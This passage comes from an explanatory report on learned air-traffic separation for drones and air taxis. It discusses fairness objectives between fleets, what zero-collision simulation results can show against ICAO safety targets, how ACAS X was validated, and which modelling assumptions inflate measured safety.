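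An objective that sums over drones also gives more weight to companies with larger fleets. Saving 10 seconds for each of one company's 90 drones would outweigh delaying each of a rival's 10 drones by 89 seconds. Averaging within each company first would give the two companies equal weight, but each drone in the smaller fleet would then count nine times as much as one in the larger fleet.

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a family of objectives with a parameter $\alpha$. The objective approaches the sum of the expected returns as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and the lowest expected return as $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns, which must therefore be positive. Separation rewards are mostly penalties, so a designer would first have to add a positive term, such as the value of each delivery.

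A weighted sum with fixed weights fits the Dec-POMDP, as a plain sum does, but the worst-off measure generally doesn't. If two companies take turns giving way, and the one that gives way loses 1 point, each has an expected return of −0.5 per encounter, so the worst-off measure is also −0.5. A team reward equal to the lower of the two rewards in each encounter would be −1 every time, so it would not reflect the benefit of taking turns.

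### Right of way between companies

A common right-of-way rule can prevent some of these problems without requiring companies to share policies or agree on an objective. For example, a rule that the drone closer to a merge goes first selects one of the equilibria, so separately trained fleets can follow the same convention.

The selected equilibrium may still be inefficient or unfair. A rule based on distance may make a drone give way even if slowing down is much worse for it than for the other aircraft. The rule could also encourage companies to fly faster before a merge to gain priority.

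*Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) points out that when two aircraft have different priorities, one necessarily deviates more than the other. Changing priorities during a flight may be unsafe, so the study suggests updating them between flights based on how much each aircraft has already had to deviate. Rules without explicit priorities can also become unfair if the same aircraft meet in the same positions every day. According to the study, the only remedy is then for aircraft to vary their daily trajectories.

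## What simulation results can establish about safety

Aziz and Wei's one-layer transformer had no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in tests on a merge followed by an intersection. A result like this puts an upper limit on how often the policy fails in that simulator, and the limit depends on how much traffic the test contained.

### What zero failures means

If an episode has probability $p$ of containing an NMAC, the probability of $n$ independent episodes without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence:

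$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 episodes, the limit is about 3 in 1,000. A policy that bad would still pass the test one time in 20.

Aziz and Wei tested three separately trained networks of each type, so this limit applies to each network on its own. A route across their 60-nautical-mile sector takes about 33 minutes at 110 knots. With an average of about ten aircraft, an episode contains roughly 6 flight hours, and 1,000 episodes contain roughly 6,000. A network with no NMACs in 1,000 episodes could therefore still have a rate of up to one per 2,000 flight hours.

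The thousands of time steps within an episode don't count as separate trials, because the traffic barely changes from one second to the next. The limit also applies only to traffic like that in the test.

### The target level of safety

ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) defines the target level of safety as the level of risk considered acceptable in particular circumstances. It defines collision risk as the expected number of mid-air accidents due to loss of planned separation in a given airspace over a given number of flight hours, counting each collision as two accidents.

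For aircraft flying 1,000 feet apart vertically between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, the target is $5 \times 10^{-9}$ fatal accidents per flight hour from loss of vertical separation due to any cause, or one collision per 400 million flight hours. Errors in the aircraft's height-keeping systems may account for at most half of this, a limit that was set before the overall target. In the 1980s, national studies proposed values for this limit between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$, mostly by projecting past accident rates forward to about 2000, and ICAO's experts settled on $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$.

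*Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* describes ICAO's en-route collision target as $5 \times 10^{-9}$ "per dimension", so the target for vertical separation covers only part of the total collision risk. These targets were not written for air taxis or drones, but they give a sense of scale. The table converts the limit from 1,000 episodes without an NMAC into accident rates, using the two earlier estimates of how often an NMAC is a collision.

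| | 1 in 10 NMACs is a collision | 1 in 200 NMACs is a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per flight hour allowed by the test | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Multiple of the target | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Clean episodes needed to reach the target | 20 million | 1 million |

The policy may be far safer than this, but 1,000 episodes are too few to tell.

Aviation authorities also use modelled risk, rather than collision counts, to show that airspace meets the target. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) explains how experts review every reported case of an aircraft at the wrong altitude and record how many minutes it spent there and how many flight levels it crossed. A model converts these figures into collision risk. The estimate for the agency's airspace in 2024 was $0.92 \times 10^{-9}$, well within the target. PARMO, the regional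 monitoring organisation, estimated a risk above the target for Pacific airspace, where aircraft spent 880.5 minutes at incorrect levels that year.

Losses of separation could be used to estimate the collision risk of a learned policy, since they are common enough to count. Researchers would first have to establish how often a loss of separation leads to a collision under that policy, because the ratio from today's traffic may not apply to aircraft that manoeuvre differently.

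### How engineers assessed ACAS X

Most simulated flight time contains no danger, so the engineers who evaluated ACAS X simulated close encounters instead of whole flights. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the European assessment of the airliner version:

1. Collect radar data, in this case over 12 million flight hours from nine countries.
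2. Extract the close encounters and fit a statistical model to them. The safety model used 22,876 encounters.
3. Generate new encounters from the model in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally, so that their vertical separation determines whether there is an NMAC.
4. Simulate the same encounters with ACAS Xa, with TCAS and with neither.

The 9 million generated encounters lasted about 70 seconds each and represented about 30 billion flight hours, or more than 3,000 hours per encounter on average. Without a collision avoidance system, there were 3,835 NMACs. The risk ratio, which is the number of NMACs with a system divided by the number without one, was 4.9 per cent for TCAS and between 3.7 and 4.2 per cent for ACAS Xa.

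If the 3,835 NMACs correspond to all 30 billion flight hours, the rate is about one per 8 million hours. Today's air traffic control achieves roughly the same rate before collision avoidance intervenes, and that rate is a more relevant standard for a new separation method than the performance of another neural network.

A risk ratio can also be split into NMACs that the system failed to prevent and NMACs that it caused. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, reported that an early version of ACAS X caused half as many NMACs as TCAS in US tests (0.81 per cent of the number without either system, compared with 1.62 per cent). Studies of learned separation rarely make this distinction, although a knock-on conflict is one that the system caused.

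EUROCONTROL looked for conditions in which ACAS Xa was worse than TCAS, and found one between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. With the maximum permitted sensor noise and intruders that did not broadcast ADS-B, the remaining risk was 39 per cent higher with ACAS Xa, at 94 per cent confidence. The cause was a type of advisory that told an aircraft to level off after crossing the other's altitude. This weakness was not visible in the overall average, since ACAS Xa was safer across the whole airspace. EUROCONTROL also warns that failing to find further weaknesses doesn't prove that there are none.

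Simulation was only part of the assessment. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the developers also flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check that the simulations were realistic. A nine-month operational evaluation of ACAS Xa, in flights across the United States, then showed that its traffic alerts and tracking needed changes.

This method doesn't transfer directly to separation, because a separation policy influences which encounters occur, while a collision avoidance system responds to an encounter that already exists. The European simulations also contained only pairs of aircraft. Fewer than 1 per cent of observed advisories involve two intruders at once, and there were too few recorded cases to build a reliable model of such encounters. Learned separation is meant for traffic in which several aircraft interact, so its tests have to simulate the whole sector.

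Importance sampling can make such tests more efficient by generating dangerous traffic more often and correcting for this in the estimate, though it is difficult to know which traffic patterns are dangerous. Suppose a certain arrival pattern occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes and leads to an NMAC half the time. It would probably not appear in 1,000 ordinary episodes. If the simulator instead produces it in half of all episodes, about 250 of 1,000 will contain an NMAC. Each counts as 0.0002 of an NMAC, because the simulator produces the pattern 5,000 times as often as it normally occurs. The estimate is then $250 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or 1 NMAC in 20,000 episodes, which is the correct rate.

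### Which way the assumptions push the results

Studies of learned separation share several simplifications, most of which make the policies look safer than they would be in real traffic.

| Assumption | Effect on measured safety | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft can change only their speed | mostly too low | they can't turn or climb out of a conflict |
| Routes are fixed | too high | conflicts occur at a few predictable points |
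| Broadcasts are accurate and immediate | too high | real position reports can be wrong, late or missing |
| All aircraft are identical and use one policy | too high | every aircraft behaves as the others have learned to expect |
| Aircraft disappear after an NMAC | too high | they can't cause any further conflicts |
| The baseline is weak | no effect on the count, but exaggerates the improvement | almost any reasonable policy would do better |

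Limiting aircraft to speed changes also has advantages for the policy, because an aircraft that stays on its route can't turn into the path of traffic beside it, and three possible actions are easier to learn than dozens. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* cites studies in which speed advisories helped little in the last minute before a collision but may be more useful earlier, so the restriction matters most when a policy acts late.

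Fixed routes are also becoming less typical of airliner traffic. The control system at Maastricht handles the upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. It contained nearly 9,000 navigation points at the time of EUROCONTROL's assessment, up from about 2,000 ten years earlier.

Learning studies that assume identical aircraft usually also assume that each aircraft carries out every advisory immediately. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, by contrast, pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory, and in some tests one pilot ignored it.

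Removing aircraft from a simulation after a near mid-air collision (NMAC) helps unsafe policies most, because they have the most NMACs and so lose the most traffic. This can make the gap between a good policy and a bad one look smaller than it is. Removal is also unrealistic, since at least nine in ten NMACs are not collisions and both aircraft would normally keep flying.

The same percentage improvement can be stronger or weaker evidence of safety, depending on the baseline. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained aircraft to change heading, speed and altitude. In their densest traffic, the policy had a success rate of 94.1 per cent and about 59 per cent fewer NMACs than the next-best learning method. Holland and colleagues found that ACAS X had a 59 per cent lower risk ratio than TCAS, which large airliners worldwide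 must carry. The ACAS X result is much stronger evidence of safety because TCAS was already well established as safe.

### Why rewards can rise while failures remain

Aziz and Wei's one-layer transformer earned the highest return in training, 83.1 compared with 78.8 for the two-layer version, but had more NMACs in testing. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with 13 NMACs in 12,000 episodes for the one-layer networks and 3 for the two-layer ones, if each NMAC counts once for each aircraft involved. If the episodes were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, though one poor network among the three could account for it.

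The average return hardly reflects events as rare as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). An NMAC takes 100 points from an aircraft and ends its future rewards, for a total loss of perhaps 180 points. If this happens on 1 flight in 1,000, the average return falls by only about 0.2 points, which slightly better speeds for the other aircraft can easily offset.

Rare failures also give the policy little to learn from. Training covered 75 days of traffic, or roughly 800 episodes. At the one-layer transformer's final failure rate in the training layout, that much traffic would contain about two NMACs. The penalties for lost separation still provide some guidance, but the policy gets almost no direct experience of NMACs even while its failure rate is still far above the target level of safety.

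Researchers can search for these failures instead of waiting for them to occur. In adaptive stress testing, a second reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation and looks for the most likely way to make the system fail. This reveals weaknesses but doesn't measure how often the failures would occur in normal traffic.

### Why the studies can't be ranked

Sharifi and colleagues' two learned fleets had 0.22 NMACs per episode, about 100 times as many as Aziz and Wei's one-layer transformer, but this difference is almost no evidence of which policy is better.

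The studies use different distance thresholds to define an NMAC. An aircraft flying through randomly placed traffic sweeps out a strip twice as wide as the threshold, so the number of NMACs grows in proportion to the threshold. Aziz and Wei's 500 feet would produce about 1.5 times as many as Sharifi and colleagues' 100 metres in the same traffic. Traffic density has a larger effect, because going from 10 aircraft to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Episode lengths also differ, and some studies count each NMAC once while others count it for both aircraft.

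Converting everything to NMACs per flight hour would fix the last two problems but not the others. For a fair comparison, both policies must be tested on the same arrivals and routes, with the same thresholds, as TCAS and ACAS X were. Li and colleagues mention BlueSky-Gym, a set of standard training environments based on the BlueSky simulator, which would make such a comparison easier.

### Closer to real operations

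*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies for simplifying the controller's job. Most leave out altitude changes and place no limit on the number of instructions, although each one takes up radio time and a pilot's attention. One study that Carvell and colleagues consider closer to the full task still penalises only actual losses of separation. A policy trained this way can leave two aircraft on a collision course and rely on a later instruction to turn one of them, which no controller should do because the radio might fail. Carvell and colleagues aim to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart even if they receive no further instructions.

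Their work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They use a digital twin, a detailed simulation that updates every six seconds, like British radar. The agent learns to turn aircraft in small steps, and a penalty for frequent instructions encourages it to issue them in short bursts. A separate program then combines each burst into one instruction, so three left turns of 10 degrees become one left turn of 30 degrees. An agent with five actions guided aircraft along routes about as well as one trained with 37.

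The central agent receives the states of all the aircraft and chooses their actions, so the aircraft do not have to coordinate silently. However, the number of inputs and actions it handles grows with the traffic, and it depends on a working link to every aircraft. The avoidance experiments involved only two aircraft at the same altitude in an artificial sector, so their traffic is less realistic than that of most multi-agent studies, although their instructions are more realistic.

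Carvell and colleagues also point to the Machine Basic Training framework, which adapts the curriculum for trainee human controllers into performance objectives for AI controllers. These objectives cover skills that a count of NMACs leaves out, but meeting them would not by itself show that failures are rare enough.

The learned separation results discussed so far all come from simulation. ACAS Xa does have an approved standard, but its developers computed its table of advisories from an explicit model of how aircraft and pilots behave, rather than training it by trial and error. The standard includes the code, and manufacturers must then show that their equipment complies and is safe to install on a particular type of aircraft. It would be hard to approve a network this way if each company trained its own and kept it private.

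Formal verification could supply part of the missing evidence. Researchers have applied it to neural networks that compress the ACAS X tables, checking, for example, that a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Unlike a simulation, such a proof covers every situation that meets the stated conditions. So far, these proofs concern one aircraft's response to one intruder, so they do not cover knock-on conflicts, which depend on how several aircraft respond to each other.
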